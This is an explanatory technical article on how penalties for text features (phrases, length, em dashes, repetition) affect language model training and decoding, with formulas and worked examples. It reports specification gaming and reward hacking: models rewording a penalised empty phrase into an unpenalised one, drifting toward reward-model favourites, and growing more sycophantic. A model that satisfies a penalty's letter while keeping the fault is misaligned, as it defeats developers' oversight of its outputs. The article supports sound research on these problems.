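# How penalties on text features distort what language models write

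## What a penalty on a text feature is

A penalty on a text feature lowers a language model's reward, or the probability of its next word, when the text has a certain surface property, such as a length above some limit, a repeated sentence, a dash or a stock phrase. Developers add such penalties to get rid of habits that readers complain about. Software can count words and match phrases instantly but has no comparable way to measure good writing, so developers penalize the feature as a stand-in for the fault, even though a text can have either one without the other.

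In an invented but ordinary case, a model keeps telling users, "It is important to note that every situation is different." The sentence adds nothing to most of the answers that contain it. The developer writes a rule that subtracts half a point from the score of any answer containing "it is important to note", then trains the model further. The model stops using the phrase and instead writes, "Keep in mind that no two situations are alike." Its answers still contain the same empty statement, now in wording that is harder to search for.

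### The penalised reward

In this kind of training, the language model is a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The answer a user reads is one sample from that distribution. Training shifts the distribution towards responses with a higher reward, a number assigned to each response. In arithmetic, a program can check the answer and assign the reward. Nobody can write such a program for a short story or a counselling session, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. The reward model gives each response a score, and in the usual design the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would choose one response over the other. The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality people want.

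Many of the relevant experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Training then makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Developers commonly add a KL term, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting distribution. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

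A penalty changes the reward before any of this comparison takes place:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ f(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y the response. R(x, y) is the original reward, often the reward model's score. The function f(x, y) measures the text feature, for instance as 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if absent, or as a word count. The developer chooses λ (lambda), a positive number that converts a unit of the feature into units of reward. R′ is the reward that training uses. In the invented case λ is 0.5, so an answer with the stock phrase and an original score of 3.0 drops to 2.5. A rewording that the reward model scores at 2.8 now beats it, even if the rewording has no substance.

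The same equation covers length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted λ for every hundred tokens (words or word fragments) and ran the training with λ set to 0, 4 and 8.

### Four shapes of penalty

The function f in the equation can take different forms. A binary penalty subtracts the same amount for one occurrence as for twenty. A per-occurrence penalty subtracts points for each one, and a capped penalty does the same up to a maximum. A threshold penalty subtracts points only for occurrences beyond a set number. With λ at 0.5, the points lost for n uses of a phrase are as follows:

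| Kind of penalty | f for n uses | 1 use | 3 uses | 10 uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 if n is at least 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Per-occurrence | n | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Capped at three uses | the smaller of n and 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Threshold of two free uses | n − 2, and never below 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

Under the binary rule, repeating the phrase after its first use adds no penalty. The per-occurrence rule penalizes long texts more heavily, because even normal usage adds up.

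A threshold suits features that are faults only in excess. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to caption images, uses one to penalise hedging. It detects hedges with a fixed list of patterns that match words such as "possibly", "seems" and "some kind of". It allows one hedge per 90 words without penalty, or one to three in a typical caption of 150 to 300 words. Each further hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five excess hedges cut it to about 61 per cent of its original value. Because this penalty multiplies the reward rather than subtracting from it, as the equation above does, an excess hedge removes more points from a good caption than from a poor one. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) uses a similar threshold for length. Its reward is unaffected until the output is more than five words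 longer than a reference text, and then shrinks exponentially.

A penalty can also be capped by accident. In a mathematics experiment, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.5 when the solution lacks a boxed final answer and 0.3 when the reasoning is circular, but never lets the total fall below zero. A solution that scores 0.2 before penalties drops to zero if the box is missing, so circular reasoning can't lower its score any further.

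None of these shapes can penalise a feature for appearing too often across many responses, because f is computed from one response at a time. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a counsellor's replies. When they trained on the reward model's score alone, the share of replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. One such reply is harmless, and the opening becomes a tic only when most replies use it. A penalty on the opening "Okay" lowers the score of each reply that uses it by the same amount, however common the opening is.

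### Where a penalty acts, and what measures the feature

A penalty on the training reward changes the model itself, and the change remains after training. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and lower the probabilities of particular tokens while it generates text. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) presents one tool that does this, the Antislop Sampler, which suppresses overused phrases. When a listed phrase appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again.

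Finally, developers can intervene when they select training data, by discarding texts that contain the feature or pairing them with preferred alternatives. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company audited, this reward gave higher scores to outputs with those words than to outputs without them. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered texts with creature words out of the training data. Its search for related tic words also turned up "frog", but most uses of that word were legitimate, so filtering on it would have discarded many good texts.

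One of these interventions can supply training data for another. Paech and colleagues turned the sampler's interruptions into training pairs. The first token of the unwanted phrase was the rejected choice, and several coherent alternatives were the preferred ones.

A penalty applied at any point needs a way to detect the feature. In a hard-coded penalty, people write a fixed rule, such as a word list, a pattern or a length limit. The alternative is a judge, a language model that reads the response and decides whether it shows a behaviour described in words. Dynalize, the method of Baldo and colleagues, uses language models both to write the penalties and to apply them. Every five training steps, a large model examines 32 recent responses for bad habits that the reward model appears to reward, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response against the current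 list, and the method deducts half a point for each match. One penalty describes replies that ask two or more distinct questions in a single turn, which would be hard to write as a text pattern because the questions may contain any words.

A fixed rule takes almost no computing power, whereas a judge must be run on every response in training. The rule also scores the same text the same way every time, and a developer can work out in advance how much it will deduct. *ClaimDiff-RL* sets its rate so that a single excess hedge lowers the score by a noticeable amount that the caption can still make up. Anyone can check this against the formula. Some rewards combine a rule with a judge. In the mathematics experiment above, a rule detects the missing box and a model flags the circular reasoning.

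Developers also have a real defect to correct in reward models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists verbosity, politeness and formatting among the surface traits that earn high scores from reward models without making a response better. When Baldo and colleagues trained on the reward model alone for creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In their counselling runs, the reward model's score kept rising while the result on an outside benchmark, scored from 1 to 6, fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. Developers who do nothing about text features may therefore still be training the model to produce them.

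### Specification gaming

The developer with the stock phrase ran into a problem that is much older than chatbots. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the task specification, not the learning algorithm.

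Many writers call the same thing reward hacking, and Wang and colleagues treat the terms as synonymous or closely related. The formal definitions of reward hacking are narrower, which matters for penalties. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important, but its proxy counts only the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the true reward ranks them the other way round.

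Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies that may choose actions at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies alike or one gives every policy the same value. A reward model's score minus a phrase count will almost never rank policies exactly as true quality does, so no choice of λ makes it safe in this sense. The proof shows that a harmful change exists among the possible policies, but leaves open whether training will find it, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definitions conservative.

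*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when the trained policy has a lower true reward than the base policy it is compared with. The invented case does not meet this definition, because replacing one empty sentence with another did not make the answers worse. It is still specification gaming in the sense of Krakovna and colleagues, because the policy followed the letter of the rule but missed its purpose.

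### Three outcomes

After a penalty takes effect, the count of the penalised feature usually falls, but a developer can't tell from the drop alone which of three different things has happened.

Removing a feature may also remove the fault it indicates, which is a real improvement. Paech and colleagues used their sampler to remove every listed phrase from a model's fiction, and its writing-quality score rose slightly above that of the unmodified model. Another language model assigned the score using a rubric, so the score is also a proxy, though a broader one than a phrase count. Dynalize scored 3.80 on the outside benchmark at the end of its counselling run, compared with 3.37 without penalties. The model that graded those conversations had also written the penalties, which could have biased its grades, but two other grading models found a gap in the same direction.

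The policy may instead have moved to a substitute form, which is wording that avoids the penalised feature but keeps the fault. Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) found in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* that English-to-Czech translation systems given a list of forbidden words often produced a different surface form of a forbidden word. *ClaimDiff-RL* warns that its captioner may learn to hedge in ways that the pattern list does not match.

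A model may also be able to get around a judge's penalty by rewording the fault. In the counselling run, Dynalize penalised unrequested scientific explanations at step 25. It later added penalties for over-elaborate clinical rationales (step 57), "mini-lectures" (step 102), over-explained techniques (step 162) and explanatory narratives before a proposal (step 177). The list would look much the same whether one fault, lecturing the patient, kept returning in new wording or the model that wrote the penalties had split one broad fault into narrow descriptions.

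Finally, the penalty may change the feature it targets but also affect a property it does not target. Lamparth and colleagues found this when they tested a length penalty on a small model with three billion parameters. Responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone. Accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and held steady on a multiple-choice test. With λ at zero, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes, not the rest of the training.

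Of these outcomes, only the substitute form is clearly specification gaming, because the penalty fails to achieve its purpose. Whether the side effect also counts depends on whether one considers the penalty alone or the whole reward. Judged by the penalty alone, it does not, since the developer asked for shorter answers and got them. Lamparth and colleagues consider the whole reward. If optimisation shifts from length to another feature and true quality does not rise, they call this bias substitution and count it as a new type of reward hacking. They distinguish it from contaminated success, where quality rises even though another feature drifts, and from overcorrection, where quality falls without such drift.

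## How a penalty changes which outputs become likely

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so if a penalty lowers the probability of some responses, the probability of others must rise. There is an exact formula for how the probability is redistributed in an idealised version of training, where the policy can be any distribution and training finds the best one.

### The reweighting formula

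Training with a KL term looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible for each prompt x:

(average of R(x, y) under π) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting policy, and β (beta) sets the price of moving away from it. The policy with the highest value is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

A response's new probability is its probability under the starting policy times e^(R/β), where R is its score, divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses. If one response scores β points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e, about 2.72.

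*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) restates the short proof. If we solve the formula for R and substitute the result into the training objective, the starting policy cancels, and the objective for any candidate policy q becomes β ln Z(x) − β KL(q ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every q. The KL divergence is zero when q equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum, and any other policy scores lower by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula through statistical physics and control theory and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

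Now subtract the penalty λf from the reward. Since exp((R − λf)/β) equals exp(R/β) times exp(−λf/β), the new optimum is the old one with one more factor:

π′(y|x) ∝ π*(y|x) exp(−λ f(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After the multiplication, all the weights have to be rescaled so that they add up to one again. A response without the feature has f = 0, so the multiplication doesn't change its weight.

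The factor depends only on the ratio λ/β, so a penalty of half a point may have a very large effect in one training run and a negligible one in another. The scale of the reward matters for the same reason. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. Some training set-ups also divide rewards by their current standard deviation (a measure of their spread), which in effect multiplies β by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation halves during training, an unchanged λ counts for twice as much relative to the KL term.

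### Four ways to write one sentence

Suppose a model often writes two related statements in one of four ways: with an em dash, with a semicolon, as two sentences, or with a spaced hyphen. The reward model scores all four equally. A developer then adds a penalty on em dashes with λ/β = 2, which multiplies the weight of the em dash version by e⁻², or about 0.135.

| Form | Share before | Weight after penalty | Share after rescaling |
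|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 50% | 6.8 | 12% |
| Semicolon | 25% | 25 | 44% |
| Two sentences | 20% | 20 | 35% |
| Spaced hyphen | 5% | 5 | 9% |

The weights now add up to 56.8 instead of 100, so rescaling multiplies each of them by 1.76. The probability of every unpenalised form grows by this factor, whether or not the form is better writing. If the real fault was that the model strings loosely connected thoughts together, semicolons and spaced hyphens preserve that fault, and they receive 60 per cent of the probability that the em dash lost. A higher λ does not improve that split. As λ grows without limit, the shares approach 50 per cent semicolons, 40 per cent two sentences and 10 per cent spaced hyphens, the same proportions the three forms had among themselves before the penalty.

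The penalty contains no information about which replacement for the penalised feature is good. A good replacement becomes more likely than the others only if the starting policy already uses it often or the original reward already favours it.

Dymetman proves that, among all distributions with the same average amount of the feature, the reweighted distribution is the closest to the old one in KL divergence. The penalty therefore brings the em dash down to 12 per cent with the smallest possible change by that measure. But KL divergence only compares probabilities, and a change that is small in that sense can still do a reader more harm than good.

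Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same property to calculate how large a penalty should be. Their feature is whether the response agrees with a user's false belief. They find the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common than in the starting policy. In the notation used here, that penalty is λ = β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this value is negative. m₁ is the average of exp(R/β) over the starting policy's responses that have the feature, and m₀ is the same average over those that lack it.

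Suppose training on the reward alone would raise the em dash's share from 20 to 50 per cent. Its odds would go from 1:4 to 1:1, so the ratio m₁/m₀ would be 4, and a penalty of 1.39β would bring the share back to 20 per cent. The right λ differs from prompt to prompt, so a single value can hold the feature at its old level only on average. Shapira and colleagues also warn that any practical detector of agreement will be noisy, and that optimising against it risks exploiting its errors.

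### Drift in features that nobody penalised

The four versions of the sentence differ in one respect only. Real responses differ in many respects at once, and the formula reweights whole responses, with everything that is in them. Let g be any other quantity that varies between responses, such as the number of hedges. Its average under the penalised policy is a ratio of two sums over all responses:

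E[g] = Σ g(y) π*(y) exp(−λf(y)/β) / Σ π*(y) exp(−λf(y)/β)

To see how the average moves as the penalty rises, differentiate with respect to λ. Each exponential contributes a factor of −f/β, and the quotient rule gives

dE[g]/dλ = −(E[fg] − E[f]E[g])/β = −Cov(f, g)/β

The covariance Cov(f, g) is positive when f and g tend to be high in the same responses, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. Penalising f therefore also lowers the average of any feature that tends to occur with it. If g is f itself, the covariance is the variance of f, which is never negative, so the penalty cannot raise f's average.

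When g is the true quality of the text, a small increase in the penalty improves the writing only if the feature is associated with lower quality among the responses the policy currently gives to the same prompt. A correlation across a whole dataset can be misleading. For example, hard questions may get longer and worse answers than easy ones, even when the longer answers to any single question are better.

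Here is a case with numbers. A model gives one of four answers to a question, all equally likely:

| Length | Hedges | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0 | 25% | 64% |
| 200 tokens | 1 | 25% | 24% |
| 300 tokens | 1 | 25% | 9% |
| 400 tokens | 2 | 25% | 3% |

The penalty is one unit per 100 tokens, with λ/β = 1, so each additional 100 tokens multiplies an answer's weight by 0.37. The average length falls from 250 tokens to 151, and the average number of hedges falls from 1 to about 0.39, although the penalty applies only to length. If the lost hedges were warranted, the model has become overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues observed a rise in expressed confidence when they penalised length.

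The covariance in this case starts at 0.75 and falls to 0.41 by λ/β = 1, because the shortest answer becomes increasingly likely. If the covariance had stayed at 0.75, raising λ/β from 0 to 1 would have left an average of only 0.25 hedges.

The side effect can even change sign as the penalty grows. If the same four answers contain 2, 0, 1 and 3 hedges, from shortest to longest, the average is 1.5. A mild penalty with λ/β = 0.5 lowers the average to 1.38, because it mainly suppresses the longest answer. At λ/β = 2, most of the probability is on the shortest answer, which has two hedges, and the average rises to 1.75. A developer who tested the mild penalty and then quadrupled it would get the opposite side effect from the one in the test.

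Shapira and colleagues describe a similar reversal for rewards, where rare responses with extreme scores can dominate under strong optimisation. They also give an exact formula for changes of any size, which replaces f in the covariance with the exponential weight. Lamparth and colleagues analyse a case where the covariance stays fixed, in which length and another feature follow bell curves with correlation ρ. Removing a reward of a points per unit of length shifts the other feature by −ρa/β, however strong the correction. If length also correlates with what makes answers good, quality falls in the same way.

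Shapira and colleagues tested with real reward models whether such a relationship, measured in advance, predicts the direction of drift. They took questions in which the user states a mistaken belief, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. They then sampled N new responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one (best-of-N). As N increased, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and rarer on the others. The test used a reward instead of a penalty, and selection instead of training, so it supports the mechanism more than any particular prediction about penalties.

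### What happens in one GRPO group

According to *DLER* (2025), work on shorter reasoning commonly combines GRPO with a reward for correctness and a length penalty. GRPO reinforces or discourages each sampled response according to the sign of its advantage, without ever computing the formula. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table below follows Baldo and colleagues in leaving out the division, which would change the sizes of the advantages but not their signs.

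For example, a group might contain four responses to a question with a checkable answer. A correct response earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the penalty subtracts λ if the response contains the feature.

| Response | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, without feature | +0.5 | +0.75 | +1.1 |
| Correct, with feature | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.1 |
| Wrong, without feature | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.1 |
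| Wrong, with feature | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1.1 |

At λ = 0.5, training still reinforces the correct answer that has the feature, but less than before. At λ = 1.2, it discourages that answer and reinforces a wrong answer because it lacks the feature. The switch happens at λ = 1, where the penalty for the feature equals the reward for a correct answer.

Keeping λ below 1 is safe only for groups with this make-up, because the sign of a response's advantage depends on the group's average reward. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics with six responses, three of them correct. After a length penalty, the correct ones have rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong ones have 0. The longest correct response still scores higher than every wrong one, but its reward is below the group's average, and by the paper's calculation its advantage drops from 1 to −0.17. According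 to the paper, other methods that use a shared baseline for right and wrong answers, such as RLOO and relatives of REINFORCE, have the same weakness.

Shifting probability toward the two shorter correct answers seems fair for this group, and is arguably what the developer asked for. But the policy also becomes less likely to produce a long solution on problems where nothing shorter works.

When responses are otherwise tied, dividing by the standard deviation also makes a tiny penalty count as much as a large one. Suppose all four responses are correct and one has the feature. With λ = 0.1, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, and the last response has an advantage of −0.075 before the division and −1.73 after it. With λ = 0.001, the advantage after the division is still −1.73, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the penalty. Scores from a reward model rarely tie exactly, but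 the closer they are, the more a small penalty on style determines the advantages.

If all four responses contain the feature equally often, the penalty lowers every reward and the average by the same amount, so it cancels. The penalty therefore cannot reduce a habit that appears in every response until the policy happens to sample a response without it. Baldo and colleagues use groups of 16. If 98 per cent of a policy's responses contain some word and the samples are independent, every response contains the word in about 72 per cent of such groups, and a fixed penalty for its presence has no effect in those groups.

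GRPO can also change the length of responses without any penalty. Its original objective divides each response's contribution by its length, so a negative advantage has less weight per token in a long response than in a short one. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the objective as a whole favours longer responses when the advantage is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. If length changes after a penalty on some other feature, the change may therefore come partly from the GRPO objective.

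### Why a feature penalty is not reward shaping

Potential-based reward shaping is a well-known method in reinforcement learning for adding points to a reward without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer assigns a number, the potential, to every state, and each step earns the new state's potential minus the old state's. (The general version multiplies the new state's potential by a discount factor, which can be set to 1 for text.) Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the final state's potential minus the starting state's. If the final state's potential is set to zero, every path from the same start earns the same total of added points.

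For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far. If the potential is minus the number of em dashes written, the model loses one point each time it writes a dash. When the response ends, the potential returns to zero, so a response with five dashes gets its five points back. The shaping may change how quickly the model learns, but it doesn't change the ranking of finished responses.

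No later reward cancels an ordinary penalty on dashes. Lamparth and colleagues use the formula to explain why. If the whole response counts as a single step, potential-based shaping adds a number b(x) that depends only on the prompt. This multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, exp(b(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are rescaled. A feature penalty differs between responses to the same prompt, so it does not cancel.

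A penalty can leave the best policy unchanged if there is no KL term. The best policy then gives only the highest-scoring response, which stays on top if it lacks the feature or if its lead is larger than the deduction. With a KL term, the best policy is a distribution over responses, and it changes whenever f differs between any two responses that the starting policy could produce. This is unavoidable, because a developer who wants fewer dashes in the final policy is asking for a different best policy, and the 1999 guarantee covers only additions to the reward that cannot change the best policy.

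### Where the formula fails

The formula gives a new probability to every possible response, including those that never turn up in training, but an actual policy learns only from what it samples. In the punctuation example, a group of four drawn from the starting mix contains no spaced hyphen 81 per cent of the time. Suppose the model has a separate adjustable score for each of the four forms, from which it computes their probabilities. Averaged over many groups, the first step of plain policy-gradient training (without division by the standard deviation) raises the semicolon's score five times as much as the spaced hyphen's, because the semicolon turns up five times as often. Common unpenalised forms therefore grow by a larger factor than rare ones, and the KL term restores the old proportions only as training approaches the optimum. A replacement that happens to appear in early groups also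 gains an early advantage. As a result, the policy's samples can become less varied.

The formula also assumes that the developer can set the probabilities for each prompt independently. A neural network computes them all from the same parameters, so an update that makes a phrase less likely in customer-service replies can also make it less likely in a novel's dialogue, where nobody objected to it. Baldo and colleagues report a related spillover, in which patterns that their reward model favoured in answers also spread into the language model's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. Shared parameters may be the cause. But the reasoning also comes before the answer and influences it, so reasoning that contains a pattern could have become more likely because it led to answers that scored well.

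Incomplete optimisation is probably the largest source of difference between the formula and practice. Lamparth and colleagues trained with β = 0.02 and a length penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens. Under the formula, those settings multiply a response's weight by e⁻⁴, about 0.018, for every additional token. The average length fell only from 204 to 170 tokens. The reward model's scores may have limited the drop by favouring fuller answers. But at β = 0.02 a single point of reward multiplies a response's weight by e⁵⁰, so the optimal policy would put nearly all its probability on the few best-scoring answers to each prompt. Training for 600 steps is unlikely to have come close to that policy.

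The proof of the formula suggests that training can stop so far from the optimum because getting closer barely improves the objective. A policy's shortfall is β times its KL divergence from the optimum, so with β = 0.02, even a large divergence of 5 lowers the objective by only 0.1. Where the policy ends up then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, neither of which appears in the formula. Shapira and colleagues, whose analysis also assumes an exact optimum, acknowledge that approximate training may alter the effects they predict.

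The formula also does not describe how the model changes during training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that length penalties in GRPO tend to cause a premature collapse on reasoning tasks, in which responses get shorter and then accuracy drops abruptly, often early in training. In the four-answer example, by contrast, every average changes smoothly as λ rises. A developer could not foresee such an abrupt drop by extrapolating from the formula or from the first few hundred steps of a run.

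## Penalties applied while text is being generated

A developer can avoid the uncertainties of training by penalising features while the model writes. Before each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the generation software can change these scores before it picks a token. The change takes effect immediately and lasts until the developer switches it off. However, it affects only the choice of the next token, before the rest of the sentence has been written.

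The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest logits, and greedy decoding always picks the top one. Only differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing. At T = 1, subtracting α from one logit multiplies that token's weight by e^(−α) before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The arithmetic is the same as for a penalty on a whole response, with T in place of β.

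Suppose a model is summarising a lease, and the next word could be "tenant", with a logit of 8, or "renter", with a logit of 5. At temperature T = 1, "tenant" is about 20 times (e³) as likely as "renter". The model has used "tenant" so far and should keep using it, because a new term in a contract suggests a different person.

### Three penalties on repetition

*CTRL*, by Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), introduced the repetition penalty. Asked for the capital of Australia, a well-trained model gives most of the probability to Canberra but some to Melbourne and Sydney, so random sampling sometimes produces a wrong city. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, avoids that error but tends to repeat phrases or whole sentences. Keskar and colleagues kept decoding nearly greedy but divided the logit of every token already generated by θ. They found that a θ of about 1.2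 gave a good balance between accuracy and avoiding repetition. In the lease, this lowers the logit of "tenant" from 8 to 6.67 and shrinks its lead over "renter" from 20:1 to about 5:1.

Dividing a negative logit by θ raises it, which makes the repeated token more likely. For example, −2 divided by 1.2 is −1.67. Later software therefore multiplies negative logits by θ, and a code comment in MindNLP, a port of a widely used generation library, gives this reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the same two-case rule, with θ typically between 1.1 and 1.3, but wrongly says that both cases push the logit towards zero. Multiplying a negative logit by θ pushes it further from zero, so with θ at 1.2, −2 becomes −2.4.

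Even the corrected rule depends on the absolute level of the logits, whereas the original probabilities depend only on the differences between them. If the two words had logits of 18 and 15, "tenant" would still be 20 times as likely before the penalty. But 18 divided by 1.2 is 15, so the penalty would make the two words equally likely. The same value of θ can therefore have a much stronger effect on one model than on another.

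OpenAI's interface subtracts instead of dividing. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the rule as

z_j → z_j − c_j α_frequency − 1[c_j > 0] α_presence

where c_j is the number of times the model has already sampled token j. The last term, the presence penalty, is a binary penalty, and the frequency penalty before it is a per-occurrence one. The table shows the odds of "tenant" against "renter" under each rule, assuming that each word is one token and that "renter" has not appeared yet.

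| Rule | After 1 use of "tenant" | After 6 uses | After 10 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Repetition, θ = 1.2 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Presence, 0.5 | 12 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| Frequency, 0.5 | 12 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 7 |

After the sixth use, the frequency penalty makes the wrong word more likely than the right one. The same happens with any name or technical term that a text needs throughout, and with the vertical bars between and around the cells of a table. A table with four columns and 20 rows needs about 100 bars. If each bar is its own token, a frequency penalty of 0.5 has lowered its logit by almost 50 points by the last row.

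OpenAI suggests penalty coefficients of about 0.1 to 1 for reducing repetition somewhat, and warns that raising them to 2 "can noticeably degrade the quality of samples". The effect of a given frequency penalty coefficient depends heavily on the length of the text, because the penalty on a word grows each time the word is used. "The" makes up roughly one in 20 words of ordinary English, so a 1,000-word answer uses it about 50 times. With a coefficient of 0.5, the penalty would lower its logit by 25 by the end.

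Implementations also differ in which text they count. OpenAI's formula counts tokens the model has sampled. Hugging Face's Transformers, a library many developers use to run open models, also applies its repetition penalty to tokens in the prompt. SemanticDiff's *Allow Exclusion of Input IDs from RepetitionPenaltyLogitsProcessor* shows a change that lets developers exempt the prompt but keeps the old default. Under that default, if a user pastes in a passage and asks for an exact quotation, the penalty applies to every word of the quotation before the model writes anything.

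### Effects on long texts

The most detailed measurements come from science and mathematics questions, so they apply to open-ended prose only indirectly. In *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) tested two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They used questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. They ran each test five times, with up to 24,000 tokens per answer, and varied the temperature from 0 to 1, θ from 1 to 1.5 and the frequency penalty from 0 to 1. To detect loops, they used a language-model judge and searched for strings repeated at least 20 times.

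The frequency penalty, which is meant to prevent loops, failed badly even at low values. With a penalty of 0.3 and a temperature of 0, QwQ-32B repeated one token until its penalty grew too large, then picked another token and repeated that. Ginart and colleagues attribute this to the length of the output. Over thousands of tokens, the penalty in effect bans common words the model needs, and the text becomes incoherent.

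The repetition penalty did better because it doesn't accumulate, but at low temperatures up to about 4 per cent of answers still looped, depending on the model and the task. Raising θ further didn't solve this, because it made it hard for the model to produce spaces and full stops.

Ginart and colleagues propose a penalty on repeated sequences instead of single tokens. It measures repetition with a method from a file-compression algorithm, searching the last 512 tokens for earlier copies of what the model is currently writing. The penalty is largest for tokens that would extend a long copy, and it shrinks the further back the earlier copy is. It almost eliminated loops, with little or no loss in benchmark scores. The researchers were testing their own method, but they compared it with the best-performing settings of the two standard penalties. They expect it to do worse when a user wants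 repetition, for example the letter "a" 100 times.

For open-ended writing, *SweCTRL-Mini* (2023) reports a search over settings for a Swedish text generator. Without a repetition penalty, the model produced many repeated phrases. As the penalty increased, the lengths of the texts varied more, until the variation levelled off, even though length itself was not penalised. One possible cause is that the token that ends a text never appears earlier in the same text, so the penalty does not apply to it but does apply to many of the other tokens the model could choose.

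### Blocked sequences and biased tokens

Other rules forbid a token outright by setting its logit to minus infinity. To ban repeated n-grams, which are runs of n tokens, the software takes the last n − 1 tokens, finds every earlier place where the same tokens occurred in that order, and blocks each token that followed them. Hugging Face's *generation/logits_process* lists functions for collecting the earlier n-grams and computing the banned tokens.

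When n = 3, no sequence of three tokens can repeat, so if each word is one token, a text can contain "New York City" only once. The next time the model writes "New York", it has to continue with something else. The same rule prevents a song from repeating its refrain. In code, loops in different functions often start identically, so the rule forces the second loop to start differently, even if the code then fails to run.

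Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* documents a variant that stops the model from repeating n-grams found in the prompt, designed to make chatbots more talkative. In its example, Alice tells Bob that she loves cats and asks what he loves. Without the ban, the model has Bob repeat her words. With a ban on two-token sequences, he replies, "My cats are very cute." The reply is livelier but doesn't answer her question. If each word is one token, the ban would also have blocked "I love dogs," because "I love" was in the prompt.

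The same library also has an opposite setting that makes words from the prompt more likely. It is meant to reduce invented content in tasks such as summarisation, where the output should stay close to a source. Hugging Face demonstrates it with a prompt that names Alice and Bob and then starts a sentence about a third member's name. The unmodified model correctly writes that the name "was not mentioned". With the setting at 1.2, it gives the name as "Bob" twice. Whether repetition is right depends on the task, and neither setting takes the task into account.

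Developers can also make specific tokens more or less likely with a logit bias, which adds a fixed number to the logit of each token on a list. In OpenAI's interface, the number ranges from −100, which in most cases blocks the token, to 100, which in effect forces it. In an example on OpenAI's help page, "time" is banned in a completion of "Once upon a", and the model continues with "midnight dreary", as in Edgar Allan Poe's poem *The Raven*, instead of the usual fairy-tale opening.

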